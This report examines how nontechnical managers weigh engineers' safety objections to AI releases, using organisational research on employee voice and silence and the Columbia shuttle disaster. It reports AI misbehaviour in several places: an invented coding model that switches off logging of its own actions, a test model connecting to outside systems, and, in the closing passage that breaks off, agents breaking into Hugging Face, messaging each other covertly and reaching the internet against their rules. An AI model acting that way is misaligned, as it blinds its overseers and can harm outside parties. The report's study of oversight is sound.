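# How nontechnical managers weigh engineers' safety objections in AI development

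## What a safety objection is and who decides on it

Companies that develop AI test their models before release, and the engineers and researchers who run the tests sometimes conclude that a release should wait. Often a product head, chief executive, lawyer or board of directors makes the decision instead, and they may have no way to check the technical case.

In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company reports on a Wednesday that the next version of its coding assistant switched off the logging of its own actions in 3 of 200 test runs. She asks for two more weeks to find out why. The product head has to decide by Friday, because a large customer goes live on Monday. The new version passed all the automated safety tests, and users in a small trial preferred it. The product head has run software launches for fifteen years but has never trained a model. He cannot tell whether the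 3 runs are a quirk of the test set-up or the first sign of something worse, and when he asks the researcher, she says she cannot tell yet either.

### Objection, voice, silence, escalation

A safety objection is a claim by technical staff that a model, test or release carries a risk that should change the plan. Someone who raises one is seeking a different decision, rather than the repair requested in a bug report. The definition includes tests because running one can be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put stricter limits on what its research systems can reach because a model it had not yet released had connected to outside systems during an in-house cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

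Organisational researchers call speaking up "voice". Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, uses "upward voice" for the suggestions, concerns and information about problems that employees volunteer to someone above them. Job descriptions do not strictly require it, and it carries some risk because it challenges the status quo. *Dual cognitive pathways to voice quality* notes that speaking up does not always lead to better performance reviews.

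Silence means withholding a concern that one believes matters. *Reading the Wind* distinguishes it from having nothing to say, since an employee who raises few points may have few. The two look the same to a product head running a meeting, so hearing no objections doesn't tell him that the engineers have none. *I feel I have no voice*, a paper on hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes people who keep quiet because they expect nothing to change from those who do so because they fear the consequences.

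A researcher escalates when the product head says no and she takes her objection to the chief executive, or to anyone else above or outside her normal line of command. Some companies have a formal route for this. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets staff report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include at least one executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Because this route covers suspected breaches, a researcher who thinks a release follows every rule but is still dangerous has a harder case to make.

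### Nontechnical managers

In this report, a nontechnical manager is someone who has authority over the decision but cannot independently check the machine-learning evidence behind an objection. This is a matter of degree. A product head may understand user statistics better than the researcher does but not know whether a test revealed everything the model can do. A lawyer can explain what the company has promised and how a court might interpret it. Directors meet a few times a year and mostly see summaries.

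Chief executives vary most in their technical backgrounds. Sam Altman of OpenAI came from start-up investing. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a doctorate in neuroscience. Even a leader with a research background may be unable to check a particular claim. A machine-learning expert, for example, has to rely on a virologist to judge whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

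Who formally decides on a safety objection differs from company to company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, though by August the company was preparing a new version. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, approves the relevant releases. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has its general counsel on its Frontier AI Governance Board, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). At the chipmaker Nvidia, a model at the second-highest of five risk levels needs approval from a business unit leader. Of the decision-makers named in published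 policies, that leader is about the closest to the product head in the example.

Lower in the hierarchy, it is less clear who decides. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers who work with generative AI. Earlier research had found that engineers and company ethicists see product managers as the people who decide, but the product managers mostly disagreed. They saw their job as following standards set by their superiors, and many assumed that a specialist team had dealt with the ethical questions before a product reached them. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one of them said. If engineers think the product manager decides and the product manager thinks someone higher up does, an objection may not reach anyone who feels responsible for answering it.

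### What reaches the decision

By Friday the product head in the example will have several kinds of evidence, all of which are easier to read in summary than to interpret.

Evaluations are structured tests of a model. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping with a cyberattack. Safety evaluations measure how it tends to behave, for instance whether it refuses a harmful request. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. A manager who doesn't know how a score was produced may trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the research, gives several reasons for caution. Some benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A model can also score well and still behave badly.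 In one study the review describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

In red-teaming, a company pays people or sets up automated systems to attack a model and try to make it misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt to what it sees. Its findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions it has, how many rounds of attack it gets and which tools the model can use, so a model may still have problems even if a red team finds none.

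Expert testers spend time with the model and report whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI's staff call this a "vibe check", according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update it withdrew. An experienced tester can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. But the tester's finding is an impression, and a manager has no obvious way to weigh one person's impression against numerical results.

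In an A/B test, the company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how often they click thumbs-up, which answers they prefer, and how often they come back. Product heads know this method well, and it is useful for finding out whether people like the new version. It reveals little about harm that users do not notice or that falls on someone else.

Several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set thresholds for a model's capabilities and tie them to the safeguards it requires. These policies usually make conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will add specified protections before release. A precisely defined threshold can spare a nontechnical manager a technical argument, but Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rest on words such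 as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached.

Some of these tests are launch-blocking, which means that a failure stops the release until someone resolves it. Others only inform the decision. No launch-blocking test covers the researcher's finding about the logging, so the product head has to use his judgement. She saw three failures in 200 runs, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to about 4.3%. At a million runs a day, that would mean between about 3,000 and 43,000 incidents daily. Even if she had seen no failures in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. These estimates assume that customers will use the assistant much as the testers did, and they may well not.

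A manager with a doctorate in machine learning would interpret those numbers better, but could not look up the answer either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, in which methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Engineers in some older industries can show that a system meets a numerical reliability target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can yet provide similar assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The objector and the manager both have incomplete evidence, but the objector usually has a better understanding of how incomplete it is.

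### Four stages

For an objection to change a decision, four things normally have to happen:

1. Someone who sees the problem voices it.
2. The people in between pass it on, in a form that still carries its meaning.
3. The person who decides believes it, at least enough to take it seriously.
4. That person, or someone else with the power to do so, acts on it.

The stages can fail separately. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* cites inquiries into failures of care which found that staff had often raised concerns, but nobody acted on them until there was a disaster. Encouraging staff to speak up more would not have helped in those cases. Managers also don't always act on what they believe about an objection. A manager may accept that the researcher is right but release the model anyway, because a competitor is about to launch or because the decision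 is not really the manager's to make. Another may think the concern is overblown but still delay the release because the company's rules require it.

Losses compound across the four stages. If each stage succeeds 70% of the time, about 24% of objections get through all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). Raising one stage to 90% lifts the total only to 31%, so a company that trains its staff to speak up and changes nothing else should expect a modest improvement. Raising all four stages to 90% lifts the total to 66%.

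These figures are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any company. The stages also depend on one another, which can raise or lower the result. Suppose half of all companies manage 90% at every stage and the other half 50%. The average per stage is still 70%, but 36% of objections get through overall, nearly all of them at the first group of companies. Later stages also affect earlier ones. Engineers who have watched managers ignore their colleagues stop raising concerns or raise only their strongest ones, so a failure at the fourth stage later reduces the number of objections raised at the first. If engineers raise only their strongest concerns, managers will believe a high share of what they hear and may take this as a sign that they listen well.

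Acting on every safety objection would not be ideal, because some are wrong and a manager who did so would release very little.

### Where the evidence comes from

What outsiders know about these stages comes in pieces, much of it from industries other than AI.

Accident investigations give the most detailed accounts of single objections. Investigators with legal powers can collect memos, question everyone who was present and reconstruct the decision hour by hour. But they investigate only after something has gone wrong, so there is no such record of objections that managers overruled without consequence.

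Experiments can isolate a cause. If researchers randomly assign people to hear the same advice from a confident or a hesitant adviser, a difference in how far they follow it must come from the adviser's confidence. But experiments are less realistic than decisions at work, because participants typically judge small or invented problems and none of them faces a customer's imminent launch.

Field surveys reach people in real jobs but rely on what those people report about their own work. After their interviews, Smith and colleagues surveyed 303 people in product roles. Respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing, a practice close to red-teaming. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether the policy led to the testing or whether cautious companies do both. Only about half of the respondents were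 product managers in the strict sense, and they worked in fields from retail to healthcare, so the results describe companies that use AI at least as much as companies that build it. Smith and colleagues also note that they did not observe anyone at work.

Company post-mortems, such as OpenAI's account of its withdrawn update, include details only insiders could know, such as what testers said before the launch. But the company chooses what to include, and outsiders can rarely check the account against the underlying messages. Commitments in published safety frameworks also may not match what a company does in practice, as Stelling and colleagues warned when they scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria.

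Leaked messages are valuable evidence of what a manager had heard and when, because people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. But someone chose which messages to leak, often someone with a grievance, and a reply that would change their meaning may be in another thread or may have been given in person.

Some court papers are much stronger evidence than others. A complaint sets out one side's allegations. Sworn testimony and internal documents that a judge has ordered a company to hand over deserve more weight, even though each side's lawyers pick the passages that suit them. When the parties settle, the allegations stay on file, but no court rules on whether they were true.

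## Why engineers speak up or stay silent

The product head can weigh the three failures only if the researcher tells him that they are a reason to wait. She could instead leave them in the test log, which he never reads, and say nothing at the launch meeting. Organisational researchers usually say that an employee making this choice weighs the chance of being heard against the personal harm that speaking up could bring.

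Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, liken the choice to an expected-utility calculation, in which people multiply the value of an outcome by how likely they think it is. In a simple version, a researcher speaks up if p × b is greater than c, where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, b is how much the change matters to her, and c is how much she expects to lose by speaking, such as by getting a reputation for being difficult. Futility corresponds to a low p and fear to a high c. If she puts p at 5% and c at 1, on a scale of her own, b must be more than 20 (1 ÷ 0.05) for her to speak up. Doubling p or halving c would lower that threshold to 10. If p is close to zero, though, even losing an evening to writing a memo is enough to keep her silent, and a promise not to punish her makes little difference.

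The formula leaves out emotion. Milliken and colleagues point to research showing that frightened people more readily recall whatever confirms their fear, so they may overrate the danger. The formula also assumes that staying silent does people no harm. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 84 studies covering 34,975 people, found more burnout among people who withheld more and spoke up less, with a correlation of 0.36. Burnout may lead to silence rather than the reverse, since exhausted people probably have less energy to argue.

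An engineer also has to recognise a problem before she can object to it. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. She may see this as an ordinary design trade-off and never connect it with privacy. Encouraging her to speak up will not help, because she has no concern to raise. Gogoll argues conceptually and does not estimate how often this happens.

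### Fear and futility

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes, who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on, 10 thought speaking up would make no difference, and 9 feared punishment, such as losing a promotion or their job. Most people gave several reasons, and the counts are too close for their order to mean much.

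The interviews are more useful for explaining why being labeled a "troublemaker" matters so much. Milliken and colleagues suggest that an employee with this label loses credibility, that coworkers then leave her out of discussions and cooperate less, and that she does her own job worse as a result. An AI researcher who depends on other teams for computing time and code reviews could lose a lot this way even if no manager punishes her.

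In a larger survey, Detert, Burris and Harrison found that more workers kept quiet because speaking up seemed futile than because they were afraid. Of 439 full-time workers in the Cornell National Social Survey, more than 25% had withheld feedback on routine problems and possible improvements to avoid wasting their time, and about 20% had done so for fear of the consequences. In a large multinational the researchers also studied, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor, according to an extract in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015).

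Those figures are mostly about everyday matters, such as a clumsy process or an idea for fixing it. A safety objection is less welcome, because the engineer is telling someone that a plan they have backed may be dangerous. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or mockery. Morrison notes that Liang and colleagues found it matters more for raising problems than for making suggestions. Raising a problem also tends to make people more anxious, while making a suggestion tends to make them proud, according to a research summary on the website Psych Safety.

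Fear is especially strong in steep hierarchies. In a hospital study described in strategy+business' *Create a workplace where everyone feels comfortable speaking up*, researcher Mona Weiss found that nurses spoke up far less than physicians. The nurses understood how serious the problem was, but they told her afterwards that they "did not dare to challenge the surgeon".

People seem to keep quiet about routine matters slightly more often because they think speaking up is futile than because they are afraid. Fear probably matters more when the news is bad and the listener is powerful, and a safety objection at an AI company is closer to that case. However, none of these studies compares the two reasons for withholding such an objection, and a researcher who has watched the last three launches go ahead on schedule has reason both to think objecting is futile and to fear the consequences.

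People who speak up about one thing may still withhold another. In the Cornell survey, 42% said that they spoke up from time to time but also held back when they had nothing to gain. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found a correlation of −0.15 between speaking up and withholding in a meta-analysis of 162 papers. The correlation would be close to −1 if they were two ends of one scale. How much someone speaks up explains only about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold, so a product head who hears from the researcher every week can't infer that she has told him everything.

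Sherf and colleagues also found that the two behaviours go with different beliefs. People speak up more when they think they can have an effect, and withhold less when they feel safe. A second study that followed employees over six months found the same. In *When Is Silence Golden?*, Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) pooled 168 samples with 63,134 employees and similarly found that psychological safety explained much of the variation in silence, while factors such as autonomy explained much of the variation in voice. So the simple formula describes a single decision fairly well but is a poor guide to what a manager should do, because making people feel safe and showing them that their objections have results are separate tasks.

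### What managers do to the calculation

The standard study of psychological safety, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safe taking interpersonal risks showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing mistakes. Part of this link may run the other way, since a team that has discussed a few mistakes without trouble is likely to feel safer afterwards.

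Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, surveyed 3,149 employees of a restaurant chain, including servers and cooks, about their general managers. In a second study, they followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Even after they allowed for differences in personality, employees spoke up more under managers who seemed open to input. Openness was more consistently linked to speaking up than "transformational" leadership, which relies on inspiring people with a vision. But a restaurant manager who hears that the kitchen is badly laid out can go and look at it. The product head can be just as open and still not know what to do with 3 failures in 200 runs, and the researcher may mistake his hesitation for lack of interest.

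Rank also affects whether people speak up. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and surveyed healthcare workers and employees in a wide range of industries. They found that people's feeling that they had little power was a main cause of silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much smaller among people who saw their supervisor as open to input. These findings are compatible with the Cornell survey, in which workers with different levels of education and income were about equally likely to hold back, because a well-paid engineer with a doctorate can still be the most junior person at a launch meeting.

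An engineer can be on good terms with his boss and still not feel free to warn him. MacMillan (2020) expected employees who had a good relationship with a leader to pass on more information about threats, but found that they passed on less. Milliken and colleagues interviewed a research engineer who kept quiet because a partner in his firm gave him access to a lot of information and he did not want to lose favour. A friendly product head may hear less bad news than he expects for the same reason.

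Many beliefs about when it is safe to speak come from other people's experience. Edmondson and James Detert interviewed more than 230 people at all levels of a multinational high-tech company about times when they had and had not spoken up. Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that employees held back ideas for improving their work as well as bad news. She and Detert traced this to a few beliefs that people took for granted, including that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution, and that nobody should embarrass the boss in public. Either belief would keep the researcher in the example quiet, since she has three unexplained failures and would be raising them in a launch meeting.

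Such beliefs can survive for years even if they are false, because someone who stays silent never finds out how the manager would have reacted. They also spread. Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues that they had held back, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were just as uncomfortable raising it. Shared beliefs like these can reduce the chance that a warning gets through. If three testers saw the logging failures and each independently had an even chance of speaking, the product head would have an 87.5% chance of hearing from at least one of them (1 − 0.5³). If all three based their decision on the same office story about someone who spoke up and regretted it, that chance could fall to 50%.

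### Software and AI staff

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. More than half (123) said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and only they answered the questions about what they had done. Of the 121 who answered, 30 said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem, which is 25% of that group and 14% of the whole sample.

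In the same survey, 23 of 122 respondents (19%) said they had "rarely" or "never" given their views to higher-level colleagues. In their discussion, Olson and colleagues describe this figure as the share who were uncertain whether those colleagues would consider their concerns, but it does not show why respondents held back.

Olson and colleagues also asked more directly about whether speaking up is futile. When asked how often sharing a view with higher-level colleagues had influenced the final product, 31 of 116 people (27%) said rarely or never. People who spoke up more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.585. Olson and colleagues take this as a possible sign that being ignored discourages people from speaking, but a similar correlation would appear if influential people simply spoke more.

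These figures do not transfer easily to an AI company in San Francisco or London. About a third of the respondents lived in Africa, and respondents from the Global South more often said that they could intervene. The 25% may therefore be too low for companies whose staff are mostly in North America and Europe. The respondents also described different concerns, most often privacy, followed by accessibility for disabled users. An engineer can usually show a manager that a screen reader does not work, but it is harder to demonstrate that a model sometimes switches off its own logging.

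Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's About Power*, asked software engineers about their ethical concerns and what they felt able to do about them. As Olson and colleagues summarise that work, whether a concern was dealt with depended heavily on whether the engineer could persuade a decision-maker to spend resources on it. When their concerns were refused, some engineers presented them again as financial or reputational risks to the employer, and others put less effort into their work. Engineers in precarious financial positions were less able to press their concerns. Many AI researchers can find another job quickly, which should make them bolder than most, but it doesn't give them power over the decision, which Widder and colleagues found engineers often lacked.

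Coworkers can also give an engineer a reason to stay silent. Product managers told Smith and colleagues that promotions at their companies depended heavily on shipping products, so an engineer who asks for a two-week delay may annoy the product head and put a teammate's promotion at risk. In the accompanying survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsible use means. That lack of clarity probably discourages objections too, because an engineer who does not know what her company counts as irresponsible has trouble arguing that a release is irresponsible.

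Together, these surveys make it plausible that a sizeable minority of engineers at the leading AI companies see a problem and say little, but they do not show how common this is there.

### Attempts to raise voice

In a field experiment, Coutifaris and Grant (2021, *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*) randomly assigned leaders either to ask for feedback, as managers are often advised to do, or to tell their teams about criticism they had received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety in the leaders' teams, but asking for feedback had not. Teams did not see leaders who shared criticism as less competent.

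Interviews two years after the experiment suggested why. Leaders who asked for feedback sometimes became defensive or did nothing about it, and employees noticed. Leaders who talked openly about their own faults had in effect promised to keep doing so, and their staff responded with franker comments that the leaders could use. In the terms used earlier, asking for objections and then ignoring them lowers p. The product head might do better to tell his engineers that his own boss criticised him for rushing the last launch, and to explain what he has changed since.

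The experiment measured how safe people felt but did not count objections. The same is true of a larger trial, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022), with about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis. For six weeks, managers in one group received emails and a one-page guide encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee as an individual. A second group received similar messages about removing obstacles to people's work. A control group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

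Meetings about individual needs raised psychological safety by 2.2%, and teams that started with low levels gained the most. Meetings about tasks had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The gains were small, but the treatment was only a few emails that managers were free to ignore. More important for safety objections, employees felt no more able to speak their minds in the organisation as a whole. An AI researcher who feels safe with her own team leader still has to raise her objection with the product head, who usually isn't her manager.

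Airlines have worked on this problem for much longer. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear fault, and ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain act. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and that captains involve their crews more in decisions. Airlines developed these ideas into crew resource management, which crews practise in simulators. Junior members learn to challenge a captain in plain words, and captains learn to invite such challenges.

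Airlines cannot easily show how many accidents the training has prevented, because crashes are rare and aircraft and air traffic control have improved over the same decades. The training is probably most useful to an AI company because it teaches the listener as well as the speaker. But a captain who doubts a warning about fuel can check the gauge, and will be on board if the warning is right. The product head has no similar way to check the researcher's warning, and if it is right, the harm will probably fall on customers.

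What senior leaders say may also matter. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that a clear commitment from the top "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about". This is one person's impression, but *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a research summary from SIOP, a society of organisational psychologists, lists leadership among the best-supported ways to influence whether employees speak up.

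### Whether more voice means better decisions

A product head could reasonably say he doesn't want more objections, because each one takes time to check and many will be minor. If he has forty to read before Friday, he may skim an important one about logging. People may also take their concerns to someone who can do nothing about them. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) interviewed managers and professionals in several industries for *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*. They concluded that how useful speaking up is depends on whether people speak to peers or superiors, and on whether they speak inside or outside their unit. Twenty engineers can agree with each other in a chat channel without stopping a release.

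Silence mostly doesn't remove the weakest objections, so it doesn't justify leaving things as they are. Suppose a senior engineer thinks she has a 20% chance of changing a decision and expects speaking up to do her 1 unit of harm. A junior tester with the same evidence thinks he has a 5% chance and expects 2 units of harm. The engineer will speak if changing the decision is worth more than 5 units to her (1 ÷ 0.2), while the tester will speak only if it is worth more than 40 to him (2 ÷ 0.05). These numbers are invented, but 13 of the 40 people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave their own lack of experience, tenure or rank as a reason for keeping quiet. Junior staff often run the tests, so the product head may be missing some of his best evidence along with the trivial complaints.

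He is right about the time, however. Someone who understands the models has to sort the forty objections before they reach him. If a company asks for objections without giving anyone that job, most of them will go unanswered, and its engineers will learn that speaking up changes nothing, as teams in Coutifaris and Grant's experiment did when their leaders asked for feedback and did nothing with it.

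## How warnings weaken on the way to the top

Suppose the company does give someone the job of sorting objections, and the researcher speaks up about the logging. In a large company she would probably tell her team leader, who would tell the head of testing, who would write the summary for the launch meeting. Even if all three act in good faith, the product head may read on Friday morning only that testing found "a minor logging issue, under investigation".

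### How a finding becomes a line in a summary

The team leader files the three failures as logging bugs because the company's tracking system already has that category. Engineers fix logging bugs every week, so the failures join a queue of routine repairs, and nobody further up has a reason to ask whether the logging crashed or the model switched it off.

The head of testing has one page for sixty test results. She keeps what went wrong but leaves out how the researcher found it and what the researcher could not rule out. She may also soften the wording by changing "cause unknown" to "under investigation", which is true but makes the problem sound under control.

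Meanwhile the team leader may have passed the problem to the engineers who maintain the logging software. They can repair the software but have no say over the release date. If they add a safeguard and close the ticket, everyone above them will see the problem as solved, although nobody has found out why the model behaved as it did.

Three facts together alarmed the researcher: the model itself switched off the logging, the logs recorded its own actions, and nobody knows why it happened. Each sounds mild without the others. Suppose the news is retold three times before it reaches the product head, and each fact has an 80% chance of surviving each retelling. A given fact then has about a 51% chance of reaching him (0.8³), but the chance that all three reach him is only about 13% (0.8⁹). The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people drop facts independently. A careful team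 leader who understood why the facts belonged together would be much more likely to pass on all three.

The product head has to rely on summaries, since he has no time to read sixty test reports and would not understand all of them. Other people decide what he does not need to know, and he cannot tell from the summary what they left out.

### The reluctance to pass on bad news

People also pass on bad news less readily than good news. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In a 1970 experiment, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser told participants that a stranger about to arrive should phone home, where either good or bad news was waiting for him. They were more willing to tell him about the good news. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out more ordinary reasons for keeping quiet, such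 as a history with the recipient or an obvious punishment for the messenger.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports a later field experiment in which the people passing on the news never met the recipient. Researchers deliberately left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, people who found the cards sent on more of those with good news than bad, but only when the message was important. If the same is true at work, people may be slowest to pass on the news a manager most needs. However, a team leader has a duty to pass on warnings, unlike someone who finds a postcard on a bus.

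People who hold back bad news may be protecting themselves or sparing the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people that compared good and bad news in face-to-face conversations, text messages and emails. People were more reluctant to give bad news, whichever channel they used. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good, although earlier work had pointed the other way. If a company replaces awkward meetings with a written form, its staff may therefore be just as reluctant to report bad news.

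Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and their colleagues studied the same reluctance in software projects, where people who report bad news have jobs to protect and those who receive it have budgets to protect. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) asked people to imagine working on a troubled project. Participants felt more strongly that someone ought to report the trouble when failure would do more damage, and when a colleague had behaved wrongly. Both factors would be weak in the case of the logging failures, because nobody has done anything wrong and the researcher can't say how much damage might follow.

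In another role-playing experiment, reported in *Why Didn't Somebody Tell Me?*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004) varied the organisation's climate and how easily the boss could discover the truth without help. Both affected people's willingness to report bad news. The second factor matters most for nontechnical managers, because a team leader runs little risk of being caught leaving something out when the product head cannot read the test logs himself.

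In a 2007 survey by Keil, Andrew Snow and Linda Wallace, software project managers said they biased about 60% of their status reports, making them too optimistic twice as often as too pessimistic. Roughly 40% of the reports were therefore too optimistic, 20% too pessimistic and 40% unbiased, so an executive who assumed every report was too optimistic would misjudge more than half of them. Most of the reports concerned lateness and cost, which come to light eventually however managers report them, but a rare fault in a model may stay hidden until it hurts someone.

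### Columbia, January 2003

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. On 16 January, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank. According to a teaching case based on the accident board's findings (NASA, 2013), the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, near the carbon panels that protect the wing's front edge from heat. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the resulting breach and destroyed the wing from inside.

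NASA had already come to see falling foam as routine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* recounts that design engineers had once been extremely concerned about it, because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. But shuttles kept coming home despite the falling foam, and managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights, an example of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) estimates that foam had come off this part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002, foam from the same area struck a booster on another shuttle. Managers asked for a study instead of declaring an in-flight anomaly, which would have demanded more attention, and let the study's deadline slip past Columbia's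 launch.

The day after that launch, analysts who reviewed the film saw the strike, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Bob Page, who led the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The military had cameras and telescopes that might be able to take them, and Hale knew how to ask for them. On 21 January, a manager at a NASA contractor made a similar request to another shuttle manager, Lambert Austin. The same day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the debris, emailed a manager in his engineering department to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. The board counted these as three separate requests and found at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to its account of the flight on Spaceflight Now.

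On 22 January, Hale and Austin contacted defence officials outside the official channel. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, heard about it and asked colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures. None knew of one. She did not ask Rocha's team, which wanted the pictures, and NASA withdrew its request to the military about 90 minutes after making it. A NASA official then wrote to the military to say future requests should come through the proper channels.

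Rocha had weakened his case by going through the engineering department instead of the managers running the flight, who took the request as something engineers would like to have, not something the flight needed. His team learned that it had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but it could hardly do that without first seeing the wing. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads.

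Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage with computer models. It presented the results on 24 January to the manager of the engineering support room, and so many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. Engineers at the contractor Boeing had titled one slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggests that the tests had overstated the danger. Near the bottom, in smaller type, they noted that the flight conditions were far outside the test data. The tests had used about 3 cubic inches of foam, while the piece that hit Columbia measured about 1,920, or 640 times as much.

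The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". The board drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of data, who also pointed out that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times with several meanings. Later that morning, the support-room manager gave Ham's team a short spoken summary that omitted even the line at the bottom of the slide. The managers concluded that the strike posed no danger to the flight.

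The reassuring message began with the engineers, so it would be unfair to blame only the last people in the chain. Rocha's team had concluded that Columbia could return safely even with significant tile damage. They based this on a model built for much smaller debris, and explained away some of its more worrying results because they believed it usually overstated damage. If they had opened with "we do not know, and we are 640 times outside our data", Ham might still have refused the request for pictures, but she would have known how uncertain their conclusion was.

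Ham also believed that NASA could do nothing about a damaged wing during the flight, which made pictures seem pointless. After the accident, a NASA study for the board concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, which was being prepared for its own flight, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. Ham might have changed her mind if she had asked for such a study during the flight, but nobody had a reason to start one without evidence of serious damage.

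The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It described barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion" and an informal chain of command that operated outside the organisation's rules. Managers had held engineers to official channels while relying on informal ones themselves. For example, they trusted the assurances of a respected specialist in heat-resistant tiles who was not an expert on the carbon panels the foam had hit. NASA's rules required Ham's team to meet every day of the flight, but it met only five times in sixteen days, which left fewer chances to object.

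### OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that names no individuals but includes a history of the warnings its staff had received.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, exchanging messages with other agents on an improvised message board. OpenAI had not set up the board or meant the agents to communicate this way. The team also saw agents reach the internet when their task rules did not allow it. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whether its members were worried, or whom they told.

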